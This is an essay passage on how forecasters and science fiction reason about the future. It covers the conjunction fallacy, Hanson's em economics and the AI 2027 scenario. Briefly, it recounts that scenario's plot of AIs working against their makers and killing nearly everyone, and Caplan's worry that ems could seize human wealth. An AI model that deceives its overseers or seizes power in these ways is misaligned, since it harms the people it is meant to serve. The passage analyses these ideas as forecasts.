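In 2006 Yudkowsky posted a draft of his section on the conjunction fallacy to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Loosemore (2006) replied in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* that readers take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist. He thought a clear question would add that she might or might not be one. Tversky and Kahneman had already tried nearly this wording, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Loosemore's explanation also can't apply to the forecasters, as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, because each group saw only one statement. Nobody could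 have compared the two and taken the break to mean "a break but no invasion".

Loosemore had a better objection to experiments with separate groups. Students asked about a flood may not have thought of an earthquake, and so may have considered only ordinary floods. He admitted that this would need testing. Nick Tarleton made a similar point about Poland in the comments on *Burdensome Details*. If an invasion was the most likely cause of a break and the first group hadn't thought of it, the second group learned something useful from the question. The results on oil support this a little. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the gap there was small because a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway.

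The two groups' averages still can't both be right, but the mistake may be in the answers to the shorter question. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky says the forecasters should have cut their estimates for the combined event by a factor of at least four. If the problem was that the other group overlooked an invasion, that group should have raised its estimate instead. Yudkowsky partly allows for this when he adds that thinking of reasons for a break in diplomatic relations might have helped the forecasters.

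Either way, a person who has heard the detailed version has to keep her two estimates consistent. If hearing about an invasion leads her to give the invasion and the break together a 0.47% chance, she must now give the break alone at least 0.47%.

Loosemore also complained that critics misapply the fallacy to futurists, who often offer several trends or partly independent arguments for one conclusion. Suppose someone describes three independent routes to digital minds, each with a 30% chance of succeeding by itself. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. A critic who wrongly treats all three as necessary would multiply the probabilities and put the chance of digital minds at under 3%.

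Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, Richard, said that a detailed scenario usually means "something like this will happen". That is a fair defence if the author says how much of the scenario can be wrong before the prediction counts as false. Otherwise she can take credit for whatever details come true and dismiss the rest as illustration.

### Multiplying too many steps

People who know about the conjunction fallacy can overcorrect. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticizes an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver put Trump's chance of the nomination at 2%, which is about what six 50% chances multiply to. Trump won the nomination the following year. One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was unreasonable, but an analyst can make almost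 any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

Multiplying is correct only if each probability takes account of the steps before it. In the example of the eight steps, suppose the first has an 80% chance and each of the other seven has a 95% chance if all the earlier ones have happened. Then:

chance of all eight = 0.8 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 56%

This can be true even if every step, considered by itself, has the same 80% chance as before. For instance, the second step might have a 95% chance if the first happens and only a 20% chance if it doesn't. Its overall chance would then be (0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.2), which is 80%. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every individual step and still disagree about the whole:

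| How the eight steps are related | Chance that all eight happen |
| --- | --- |
| Each is independent of the others | 17% |
| Each later step has a 95% chance given those before it | 56% |
| All eight happen or none does | 80% |

The combined chance can also be below 17% if success at one step makes another less likely. For example, if cheap computers would let anyone run an emulation, governments might ban the technology out of fear. But the combined chance can never exceed 80%, the chance of each single step, so the conjunction rule holds however closely the steps are connected.

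A worked example in *Burdensome Details* treats two details as independent when they may not be. In a 1981 experiment, 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky suggests giving the cut 1 bit of improbability (a chance of 1 in 2) and support for unwed mothers 4 bits (1 in 16), which add up to 5 bits (1 in 32). But a commenter suggested that Reagan would support unwed mothers only in exchange for spending cuts. If so, the cut would be almost certain whenever he supported unwed mothers, and the chance of both would be close to 1 in 16. Another commenter replied that the two together still can't be more likely than support for unwed mothers.

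Small, habitual understatements of each step's probability also compound over many steps. If the right probability for each of eight steps is 95%, given that the earlier steps happen, the chance of all eight happening is 66%. An analyst who writes 80% for each step, perhaps because 95% sounds overconfident, gets 17%.

Even when calculated correctly, the probability of one chain of events may be much lower than the probability of the outcome it leads to. Suppose the chain has a 17% chance of happening, but wages would still collapse half the time if some step failed, perhaps because ordinary software replaced most workers. The chance of a collapse is then 0.17 + (0.83 × 0.5), or about 58%. The 17% figure is a good reason to doubt that particular chain, but not to dismiss the risk of a wage collapse.

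### When detail is useful

A commenter on *Burdensome Details* suggested that people trust detail because they learned to judge probability by listening to other people, some of whom were lying. If someone accuses a neighbour of theft and gives the time and place, the listener can check them, so a liar would risk being caught. A forecaster who says that emulations will revolt in Singapore in 2090 takes little risk, because nobody can check for decades.

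Detail is most suspicious when the outcome doesn't depend on it and nobody has given a separate reason to believe it. The guilty country's name and the villain's motive are often details of this kind. The reader can delete such details and see whether the argument for the outcome gets weaker. If it doesn't, the details should not have made the outcome seem more likely.

Other details follow from the forecast's own assumptions and can expose a contradiction. Someone who predicts a billion emulations within a year of the first one should be able to explain who built the computers and what powers them. If she can't, the reader has found a problem that was harder to see in the shorter prediction. A good explanation removes an objection, so the reader may reasonably become more confident in the forecast. This defends Hanson's book-length forecast about emulations, or *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario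 of rapid progress in AI, only to the extent that their details follow from their assumptions.

Tversky and Kahneman warn against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, but they accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. A scenario's probability is only a lower bound on the outcome's. If a forecaster has good reason to give one detailed route to a revolt a 5% chance, then a revolt has at least a 5% chance. To find out how much more, she has to consider the routes she hasn't described.

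## Forecasting from theory, scenarios and past records

Hanson thinks forecasters can improve on science fiction by using professional economics to analyse the technologies its writers like to imagine. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, he complained about the lack of scholarship on the future and proposed this approach to fill the gap. Some science fiction writers work out the engineering of starships or virtual reality carefully, but few of them know any social science, so Hanson found them combining reasonable physics with "laughable economic assumptions". Economists who look more than a few years ahead usually forget about particular technologies and assume that the economy will keep working much as it does today.

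In *The economics of brain emulations*, Hanson (2009) made a similar complaint about technologists. He argued that they may foresee a device in some detail but then rely on "amateur intuitions about the social world" to predict how it will affect people's lives, so they have trouble telling which technologies will change society most.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, carried out the plan at book length. He assumes that engineers can make emulations cheaply, then applies findings that most specialists already accept, from physics to sociology, to one area of the emulations' lives after another. Where those findings leave something open, he picks either the most likely value or a simple one that makes the next step easier to analyse. For example, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also tries to work out first what would happen if nobody made a special effort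 to prevent it, and only then considers what anyone would prefer. A novelist could hardly do the same, because a plot needs a character who tries to change what happens.

### From a premise to a prediction

An em's owner could run it faster than a human brain by paying for more hardware. Hanson calls an em that runs at 1,000 times human speed a "kilo-em", and he concludes that two kilo-ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. His condition is that the signal delay should be shorter than their reaction time. If a human takes a tenth of a second to react, the figure follows in three steps:

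1. A kilo-em reacts 1,000 times faster, in 0.0001 seconds.
2. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 30 kilometres in that time.
3. The signal has to go there and back, so the two ems can be at most 15 kilometres apart.

Hanson predicts from this, and from the general advantages of living close together, that ems will crowd into a few dense cities. He also predicts that they will hate travelling, because an hour's journey would feel to a kilo-em like about six weeks. He therefore expects them to make most things locally and to show very little interest in space travel, whereas a screenwriter would probably have them explore space.

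The physics is secure, but the other assumptions are less certain. If people could converse comfortably with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit would be 45 kilometres. Ems might also choose to run more slowly, or decide that live meetings weren't worth city rents. But a reader can see how each assumption affects the prediction, change it, and get a different prediction.

His estimate that the em economy will double in size about once a month is much shakier. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's two main arguments for it in a June 2016 Econlib post about the book. One is that some 3D printers can already make about half of their own components in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. The other is that the next era may outpace the industrial era by about as much as industry outpaced farming, or farming outpaced foraging.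 That gives a doubling time of a week to a month.

Hanson admits that this second argument is only a weak clue. It relies on just two past transitions, and in a 1998 paper he used the same kind of history to estimate a doubling time of anywhere from one month to four years. Caplan thinks both arguments are terrible. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, thinks that one of them, zoning laws, might be enough to prevent such growth, and says he'd be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Both are professional economists, so forecasts made with the tools of economics evidently still depend a lot on individual judgement.

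### How different is this from science fiction?

In an earlier post for Econlib, Caplan praised the book as "hard social science fiction", a term he thought came from the economist Alex Tabarrok. Writers of hard science fiction try to respect the laws of physics, and Hanson tries to respect the findings of social science as well. But Caplan complained that Hanson mixed excellent points with overconfident claims, and he then listed ten weaknesses.

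Hanson often argues that ems will do something because humans do it and ems are copies of humans. Yet he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. Caplan expects them to pick humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If so, facts about people in general would be a poor guide to ems. Hanson also predicts that most ems will be workaholics, about as exceptional as Olympic champions. The two disagree about how far selection would go, and no standard result in economics settles the question.

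The political scientist Henry Farrell went further in the Washington Monthly, calling the differences between Hanson's project and good science fiction "nugatory", or trivial. He enjoyed the book but doubts that social science can produce such specific predictions. In his view, Hanson assumes that competition will quickly lead societies to the most efficient arrangements, whereas Farrell thinks real firms come to resemble each other at least as much through politics and people's preference for others like themselves as through competition. He thinks social scientists can identify the forces that limit what is possible, but so can a thoughtful novelist.

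Farrell's example is Hannu Rajaniemi, whose novels also feature many emulated people. Hanson expects markets to organize most of em life, whereas Rajaniemi imagines hierarchies so powerful that markets hardly matter. Farrell considers this a serious alternative forecast because Rajaniemi's plots are mostly about heists and have little to do with the society around them. Rajaniemi therefore had less reason than most novelists to change the society to suit the plot.

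The comparison shows that the technology alone doesn't determine what the society will be like. But "nugatory" is too strong. Hanson gives reasons for his predictions, so a critic who refutes a reason knows which predictions to drop. He also didn't need to choose a war over a dull settlement to keep readers interested.

Fiction may have influenced Hanson's choice of premise, however. He describes emulation as a technology that people have often foreseen "in futurism and science fiction", and he originally proposed to analyse the kinds of assumptions that science fiction writers explore. If novelists took up emulation because it makes good stories, then his premise is partly the result of a selection effect, and his careful reasoning from it can't make it any more probable.

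Tom West, commenting on Caplan's list, couldn't believe that engineers would emulate a whole brain without also learning to alter it, for instance by removing self-awareness. To him, assuming they wouldn't looked like giving in to "the need for a human-related narrative". Hanson replied that nobody knows of a self-awareness part that engineers could remove and leave the rest of the brain working. That is true today, but West was asking about a time when engineers would have endless emulated brains to experiment on. Keeping ems human makes them easier for readers to recognize, which Cramer says a good story requires. It also lets Hanson use social science, which only covers humans, so he had a good reason for the assumption apart from narrative.

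### Hundreds of linked predictions

*The Age of Em* covers so many subjects, from cooling pipes to swearing, that it is almost certainly wrong about some of them. Hanson says in the book that the chance of events unfolding exactly as he describes is much less than one in a thousand, but he thinks the analysis can still be a useful guide to many similar futures. He chooses simple values for some assumptions to keep the analysis manageable, not because he is confident in them, which fits this aim.

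The quality of this answer depends on how the predictions are connected. Suppose 100 of them follow directly from the premise, and each has a 70% chance of being right if the premise holds. Some will almost certainly fail, but a reader can expect about 70 to succeed, and one failure doesn't affect the rest. The limit of 15 kilometres is close to this kind of prediction, because it depends on little more than the speed of light and a reaction time.

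Other predictions depend on a long chain of assumptions. Hanson expects ems to be married, religious and fond of early mornings more often than people are today. He has to assume that competition will eliminate less productive minds, that productive people today tend to have these traits, and that the same traits will be linked to productivity in a city of computers.

Many predictions could also fail together. If governments restricted copying, for instance, Hanson's forecasts about wages, work and cities would all be less likely to come true. So even if each prediction has a 70% chance, the share that comes true could be far above or below 70%.

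One advantage of linking the predictions is that critics can check them against each other. Hanson hopes that ems will respect humans' property, partly because both will depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replied on Econlib that fast ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, and about a hundred generations passed in a year, humans would face a 40% chance of losing their wealth that year.

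Caplan's calculation treats each generation's choice as independent, but if fifty generations had respected the law because it served them well, the next probably would too. Still, he has found a real tension in the forecast. For humans to enjoy even a ten-year retirement, kilo-ems would have to leave human property alone for 10,000 years of em experience, longer than any human legal system has lasted.

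### How well have past forecasters done?

Hanson claims past forecasters have shown that people can at least dimly foresee the social effects of disruptive technologies. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted this when he reviewed Hanson's book. According to *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide but unsystematic reading, futurists have been much better at judging which technologies would be possible than at predicting their long-term social consequences. If that is right, Hanson has taken on the harder task, because he assumes the technology and predicts its consequences.

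Selective examples can easily make a past forecaster look brilliant or foolish. In December 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* published John Watkins's predictions for the next hundred years. He expected wireless telephones that would span the world, but also strawberries as large as apples and an everyday alphabet without C, X or Q. Judging a forecaster fairly requires counting both successes and failures, and considering how hard each prediction was.

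Arb Research assessed past predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Karnofsky (2022), who commissioned the study, explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he chose them because they were famous for entertaining people. A good record would have meant little if he had chosen people famous for successful predictions. The researchers collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and scored hundreds of predictions. They also rated difficulty on a five-point scale, from things already generally known to prescient claims with no trend behind them.

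*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either" at prediction. Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including many that weren't obvious. Clarke had a similar rate, though Karnofsky found Clarke's successes less impressive. Heinlein got about 35% right, and some of those predictions were easy, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He also predicted both that people would cure the common cold and that they would still be looking for a cure.

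The researchers deliberately left fiction out and looked for statements in which writers were speaking for themselves, as Vinge did in his essay on superhuman intelligence, so these results don't measure how well novels predict the future. The distinction matters particularly for Asimov. According to the Big Issue, he liked to recall a story in which he had said that nobody would ever climb Everest, published seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the top.

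Scoring the fiction would be difficult. The novelist James Cambias, in *Accidental Prophets and Texas Sharpshooters*, argues that most successful predictions in science fiction are accidents. A writer invents a device because the plot needs it or it makes a good metaphor, and later somebody builds something similar. He compares writers to a gunman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The misses include antigravity, telepathy and faster-than-light travel. He also says that authors have used robots to write about slaves, oppressed workers and parenthood, but never about the machines that robotics companies make.

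Cambias thinks writers do even worse when they set out to predict or influence the future. The Arb results count against the strongest version of this claim, since half of Asimov's serious predictions came true. But we have no obvious standard for judging that rate. Karnofsky mentions two other studies of past forecasts that found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, and we can't tell which group of forecasters was better without knowing how hard the predictions were. The three novelists also gave no probabilities, so we can't tell from their record whether they knew which of their predictions were likely to come true.

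The software engineer Dan Luu examined a different set of futurists and concluded, contrary to Karnofsky and Arb, that their record is quite bad, according to a summary in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He found that people did especially poorly if they applied a few big ideas to every question and had only a "cocktail party" understanding of each subject. He admits that he chose his examples of good forecasters from memory, which could have biased the comparison. Hanson also applies a few ideas to a huge range of subjects. He knows economics far better than Luu's failed futurists knew their subjects, but that expertise lends more support to his chapters on wages and cities than to his chapter on sex.

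### AI 2027 as a forecast and a story

*AI 2027*, which a small team published in April 2025, has much more plot than Hanson's book. An American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research, and China steals its most advanced model. An employee leaks evidence that the AIs are working against their makers, and a committee votes on whether to stop. In one ending, the company races on, and by 2030 the AIs have killed nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, it slows down for a few months and humanity survives.

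This scenario has most of what Cramer says a story needs, including a struggle, a few important people and a climax in which their decision settles everything. That was partly deliberate. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, one of the team, said that a scenario feels more real and pressing to people than an abstract argument does. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Apart from persuasion, Lifland also wanted to give the many people who talked vaguely about an AI takeover a concrete version that they could disagree with.

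The team included some details that it didn't consider likely. For example, it had to give its AIs a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of those goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also thinks it less than 50% likely that AIs with the wrong goals would kill all humans. So a reader who takes the deadly ending as a straightforward forecast will think Lifland's view is more extreme than it is.

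Lifland explained why the team couldn't just choose the likeliest event at every point. Suppose that each month brings a 3% chance of something extraordinary. The likeliest event in any one month is nothing, so a writer who always picks it will describe three years without a single surprise. Yet the chance of at least one surprise in three years is about 67%:

chance of no surprise in 36 months = 0.97³⁶ ≈ 33%

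chance of one surprise in a particular month and none in the others = 0.03 × 0.97³⁵ ≈ 1%

An uneventful history is much more likely than any specific eventful one, but eventful histories are more likely as a group. This complicates Bostrom's advice to favour boring hypotheses. A forecaster who follows that advice month by month will probably end up with too dull a history, but adding a surprise means inventing details that are probably wrong. Lifland suspects that his team included too few surprises.

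The story also made the forecast hard to change. When the team began writing, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2027. By the time they published, his date had moved to 2028. But moving the story's events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team kept 2027, which most of them still considered one of the most likely years. Many readers then took the title as the central prediction, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't discuss this problem, which would arise just as easily in a long, boring story.

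### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assesses the first year of its own scenario. The team compared the pace of real progress with the scenario's pace for each numerical prediction, and estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted. They had expected AI systems to improve from 72% to 85% on a test of programming skill by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The team judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule, although the leading companies were closer together than OpenBrain and its rivals are in the scenario.

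The 65% depends on how the team averaged the results. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, so the team preferred to average by category. That choice is sensible, and since the forecasters are grading themselves, it is somewhat reassuring that it makes their forecast look worse.

The story may not have caused the overestimate, because people who forecast without one made similar mistakes. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, participants predicted a score of 88% on the same programming test by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. But they expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what they actually earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give more aggressive forecasts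 on tests. The *AI 2027* team held similar views and might have made the same mistake even if they had published only a table of forecasts.

A second problem with the 65% is that it comes from the story's predictions for 2025, which are mainly about unreliable AI assistants and rising investment. The theft, the vote and the killing come later. Good predictions about revenue show that the team understood the industry, but they provide little evidence about what a powerful AI would want. The team mainly used the grade to adjust their dates. At 65% of the original pace, the period in which AI goes from automating programming to far exceeding human ability would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their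 expected dates have since become slightly earlier.

Kokotajlo had an impressive record before *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published a scenario of the next five years in AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as almost entirely right. Its mistakes included predicting a wave of AI propaganda that never came and placing an AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy three years too late. The scenario's accuracy is real evidence of skill, but readers have heard of it because it succeeded, and they can't tell how many other scenarios from 2021 have been forgotten.

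### Scenarios and experiments

A scenario can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe it. Researchers in futures studies often write several contrasting scenarios, then work backwards to the decisions or events that could lead to each. A government could use these scenarios to look for policies that would work reasonably well in all of them. It would still need rough probabilities, because it can't prepare for everything. Tetlock's experts became worse at estimating probabilities after working through scenarios, so it may be safest to write the probabilities down first.

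The two endings of *AI 2027* form a small set of this kind. When Filan asked why a forecast should have two endings, Lifland said that a single one would have made the team look more confident than they were. But both endings follow the same theft, race and rapid progress, so readers who compare them learn about one decision and may take everything before it for granted. The team also tried to write an ending in which humanity slowed down for much longer, but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics believable. Lifland considers that difficulty a valuable finding, and it may be, but as the students who imagined an invented disease showed, people can mistake difficulty in imagining something for evidence that it won't happen.

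Another approach, which *The Science Fiction Science Method* calls "science fiction science", is to put people into an imagined future and measure what they do. Before anyone could ride in a driverless taxi, researchers asked people whom an autonomous car should save in an unavoidable crash. People wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but they preferred to buy cars that would protect their passengers. A later online version collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. Other researchers have had people take orders from a robot boss controlled by a hidden experimenter. In experiments on cooperation, people cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

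These experiments measure behaviour instead of relying on a writer's guess, but fiction can still influence the results. If the researchers describe a technology only briefly, participants may fill the gaps with details from science fiction. The technology may also turn out differently from the description. Surveys from about 20 years ago asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds, which it still can't do. The paper therefore recommends studying technologies that already exist as small prototypes and would bring moderate changes in the near future.

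A society of emulations fails every part of this test, but researchers could still check some of the assumptions in forecasts about one. For example, they could improve on Hanson's figure of 15 kilometres by measuring how much delay people tolerate in a virtual meeting. But they couldn't measure how a city of emulations would govern itself after a thousand years of its own experience.

### Is prediction the right test?

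In *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, the novelist Ken Liu (2026) thinks people should stop judging science fiction by its predictions, and that its real achievement is to provide metaphors and myths that help people think about technology. He sees the strength of Orwell's metaphor in the fact that people say "Big Brother" when they talk about surveillance, even though Orwell imagined a totalitarian state and much of today's surveillance comes from companies to which people gave up their privacy for convenience. A forecaster might worry that someone who thinks of surveillance as Big Brother will watch the government and may overlook what companies collect through her phone.

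Liu argues that science fiction can't predict the future because chance decides which technologies win. Around 1900, about 40% of American cars ran on steam, 38% on electricity and 22% on petrol. Steam was familiar and quiet, electric cars started instantly, and petrol cars were noisy, dirty and hard to start. A sensible observer would have bet on steam or electricity. Historians have since offered hundreds of explanations for petrol's victory, and Liu thinks they sound logical only because everyone knows the outcome. A writer imagining the future has to pick a winner and then build a world that makes the choice look inevitable.

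The same objection applies to Hanson, who picked brain emulation. He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations arrived. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while Lifland told Filan that he saw an even chance of AI outperforming top human experts at nearly all mental work by about 2035. If Lifland is even roughly right, Hanson may have reasoned carefully about a technology that will lose out to other kinds of AI.

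But some predictions about cars didn't depend on the engine. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl repeated a remark that a good science fiction story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". Someone in 1900 who thought about cheap private vehicles could have foreseen traffic jams without knowing whether the vehicles would run on steam, electricity or petrol. Some of Hanson's predictions may be similar. His claims about marriage and early mornings depend on digital minds being derived from human brains, but his argument about wages depends mostly on employers being able to copy workers cheaply, which would also be possible with digital minds built from scratch.

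## Expectations about copying and population growth

Stories about copied minds usually follow one original and a handful of copies. Hanson expects employers to copy a few hundred people billions of times, until most workers earn barely enough to keep running. If writers avoid such a future only because it is hard to turn into a plot, readers who learned about copying from fiction will expect far too few copies. But novels are often about mass poverty too, so Hanson's forecast needs as much scrutiny as a novelist's would.

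### Copies in fiction

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham experiments on computer Copies of himself, several of which have chosen to shut themselves down. Much of the plot is about what makes a Copy the same person from one moment to the next. "Second Chances" (1993), an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is about the rivalry between William Riker and a second Riker created by a transporter accident. The second Riker spends eight years stranded at an abandoned station, then tries to win back the woman the first Riker gave up for his career.

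David Brin's *Kiln People* (2002) comes closer to depicting a society of copies. Ordinary people make clay duplicates of themselves that last about a day, and the originals can then absorb the duplicates' memories. Even so, Brin tells the story through one private detective, Albert Morris, and the duplicates he sends out on a case.

Cramer's point about small casts explains much of this. Two Rikers are enough to raise the question of which one is entitled to Riker's life. Ten thousand would not raise it any better, and readers would struggle to tell them apart.

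Each of these works also has something that stops the number of copies from growing. Egan's Copies run many times slower than ordinary people on expensive computers, so hardly anyone would hire one. Brin's duplicates expire, so if everyone made three each morning, the number of bodies would stay at four times the number of people. The *Star Trek* duplicate comes from a freak accident that nobody tries to repeat. These limits may be there to preserve suspense, as Cramer would expect, although Egan's was also a reasonable guess about early emulations.

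There are exceptions. Hannu Rajaniemi's novels include rulers who have copied themselves in enormous numbers. In Dennis E. Taylor's *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)* (2016), a programmer's mind runs a space probe that builds more probes, each with a copy of him on board. Taylor distinguishes the copies by giving them different names and somewhat different temperaments. He also sends them to different stars, so they don't compete for the same jobs.

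A few well-known works can't show what is typical of fiction, and even a full count would be weak evidence about the future. Novelists need a small cast whether the real future holds ten copies or ten trillion, so crowds of copies would be rare in fiction either way, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Their rarity in fiction is therefore no reason to expect them or rule them out.

### A thousand names

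Today, even the best contract lawyer has a limited number of hours to sell, so thousands of less able lawyers also find clients. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson pointed out that someone could train one em as a lawyer and then make a billion copies. If that em were even slightly better than its rivals, employers would have little reason to hire anyone else.

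Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, he predicts that the 1,000 most productive clans will earn most wages, and that each will be known by a single name, like "John". He gave a smaller number in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), saying that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, interprets him as meaning clans with possibly billions or even trillions of members.

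The number of clans depends partly on when the technology arrives. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early version of the argument, Hanson (1994) argued that copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost all jobs if scanning a brain cost far more than copying the result, or if computers were already very cheap. These copies would have a long head start in experience. He concluded that delaying the technology could make the outcome less equal, because computers would get cheaper in the meantime.

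He also saw reasons why one clan might not take over a whole profession. A million copies of one person may think too much alike, which would hurt creative work. His book also discusses scenarios in which many more clans succeed, or in which clans break up. Nobody knows how much variety an economy of copies would need, so the figure of 1,000 is an informed guess.

The forecast resembles fiction more than it first appears to. Its population is vast but has only a thousand or so personalities, which are easier to keep track of than the variety of people in the real world. Hanson also predicts that ems will tell each other stories in which many characters come from well-known clans. But the small number of personalities follows from his assumption about productivity, so he would need it whether or not anyone found it entertaining.

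### When does copying stop?

Hanson illustrated the decision to copy with an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start with no possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to have a life worth living. The copy could even borrow the money for its own computer and repay it from its wages.

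Other lawyers may find this idea repellent. But as long as a few accept it, and nobody stops them, they will keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest level any of them will accept. Lawyers who refuse to make copies will face the same low wage.

To io9, Hanson described where the wage would settle. In words:

wage = cost of running the em + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra pay needed to make two productive ems compete for the job

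Suppose that running an em costs 1, training costs 10,000, and the extra pay is 0.1. With 100 trained copies, the wage has to be about 101. With a million, training adds only 0.01 per copy and the wage can fall to 1.11. Skilled ems therefore no longer earn much of a premium, because they are as easy to copy as any others. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson therefore concludes that if employers today hire fewer lawyers than they would like because lawyers cost more than janitors, an em economy would have more lawyers and fewer janitors.

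A simple model shows how far copying might go. Suppose all workers are ems, the wage starts at 100, and running an em costs 1. Suppose also that the wage falls with the inverse square root of the number of workers, where n is that number as a multiple of the starting number:

wage = 100 ÷ √n

Making another copy is profitable as long as the wage is above 1. Copying therefore stops when √n reaches 100, at which point there are 10,000 times as many workers as at the start. That takes just over 13 doublings, or a little more than a year if the number of ems doubled every month.

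| Workers (multiple of starting number) | Wage | Total wages | Left after running costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 475 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 |

Total wages rise a hundredfold while the individual wage falls to a hundredth of what it was, so Hanson can predict both great wealth and very low pay. Humans would drop out of the labour market early. A human who needed a wage of 20 to live on couldn't support herself by working once there were more than 25 times as many workers, which takes fewer than five doublings.

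The square root is an invented assumption, and the predicted population depends heavily on it. If the wage were inversely proportional to the number of workers, copying would stop at 100 times the starting number. If it were inversely proportional to the cube root of that number, copying would continue to a million times the starting number. The wage ends at 1 in all three cases, so the model supports the prediction of subsistence wages much better than any particular population.

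If cheaper hardware cut the cost of running an em from 1 to 0.1, copying in the original example would continue until there were a million times the starting number, and the wage would fall to 0.1. But each em could still buy as much computing as before, so a falling wage doesn't by itself mean a harder life.

### Three ways to stop earlier

The model assumes free entry, meaning that anyone who can profit from another copy may make one. If a single clan instead controlled all the copying and wanted as much as possible left over after running costs, it would stop at 2,500 times the starting number, with a wage of 2, because further copies would reduce the pay of existing members by more than they brought in. Hanson expected some clans to centralize such decisions. But if two clans can do the same work and don't collude, each has a reason to expand when the other holds back. Hanson says his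 wage forecast assumes that ems haven't organized to avoid competing with each other.

In his book, Hanson expects nearly all wages to come within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. One reviewer asked whether that meant 50% above subsistence or 1%. In the model, the difference has little effect on the size of the population, which would be about 4,400 times the starting number at 50% and 9,800 times at 1%. It matters much more to an em, who would have fifty times as much to spend beyond staying alive at the higher wage.

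Ems also have to be close substitutes for each other and for human workers. Hanson told MIT IDE that traditional machines are very different from people, so machines can be better at some jobs and people at others, but an em is so similar to a human that if it is better at one job, it is probably better at most. This argument is convincing for desk work but less so for jobs where customers want a particular person, or at least a human, and Hanson told io9 that human servants might become status symbols.

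The third assumption is that nobody effectively limits copying. A worldwide cap at 100 times the starting number would leave the wage at 10, ten times what an em costs to run. A minimum wage of 10 would have the same effect. Hanson replied to io9 that places with such laws would lose business to places without them, and that employers would evade the laws with hidden copies. In his book he accepts that strong global coordination could keep wages from falling, but thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

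The discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, included a less drastic proposal. A person and all her copies would count as one "citizen unit", with a fixed share of votes and a fixed basic income. Anyone could make copies but would have to support them from the unit's resources, so reckless copiers would impoverish only their own lineage.

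Another commenter pointed out that this might protect most lineages without protecting most individuals. If 99 lineages have 10 members each and one has 100,000, then 99% of individuals belong to the lineage that copied most. Most individuals would be poor, even though 99 of the 100 lineages were comfortable. The commenter also doubted that cautious lineages could defend their wealth indefinitely against more competitive ones. The proposal's author was assuming an authority strong enough to enforce the law on everyone.

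The model also includes an unexplained assumption that more workers mean lower wages. If the number of computers, factories and power stations grew as fast as the number of ems, each em might stay just as productive. Wages in the model fall because something doesn't keep up, perhaps factories at first and eventually land, energy or raw materials. How soon wages reach subsistence therefore depends on which of these runs short, and we can't work that out from theory alone.

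### Evolution among copies

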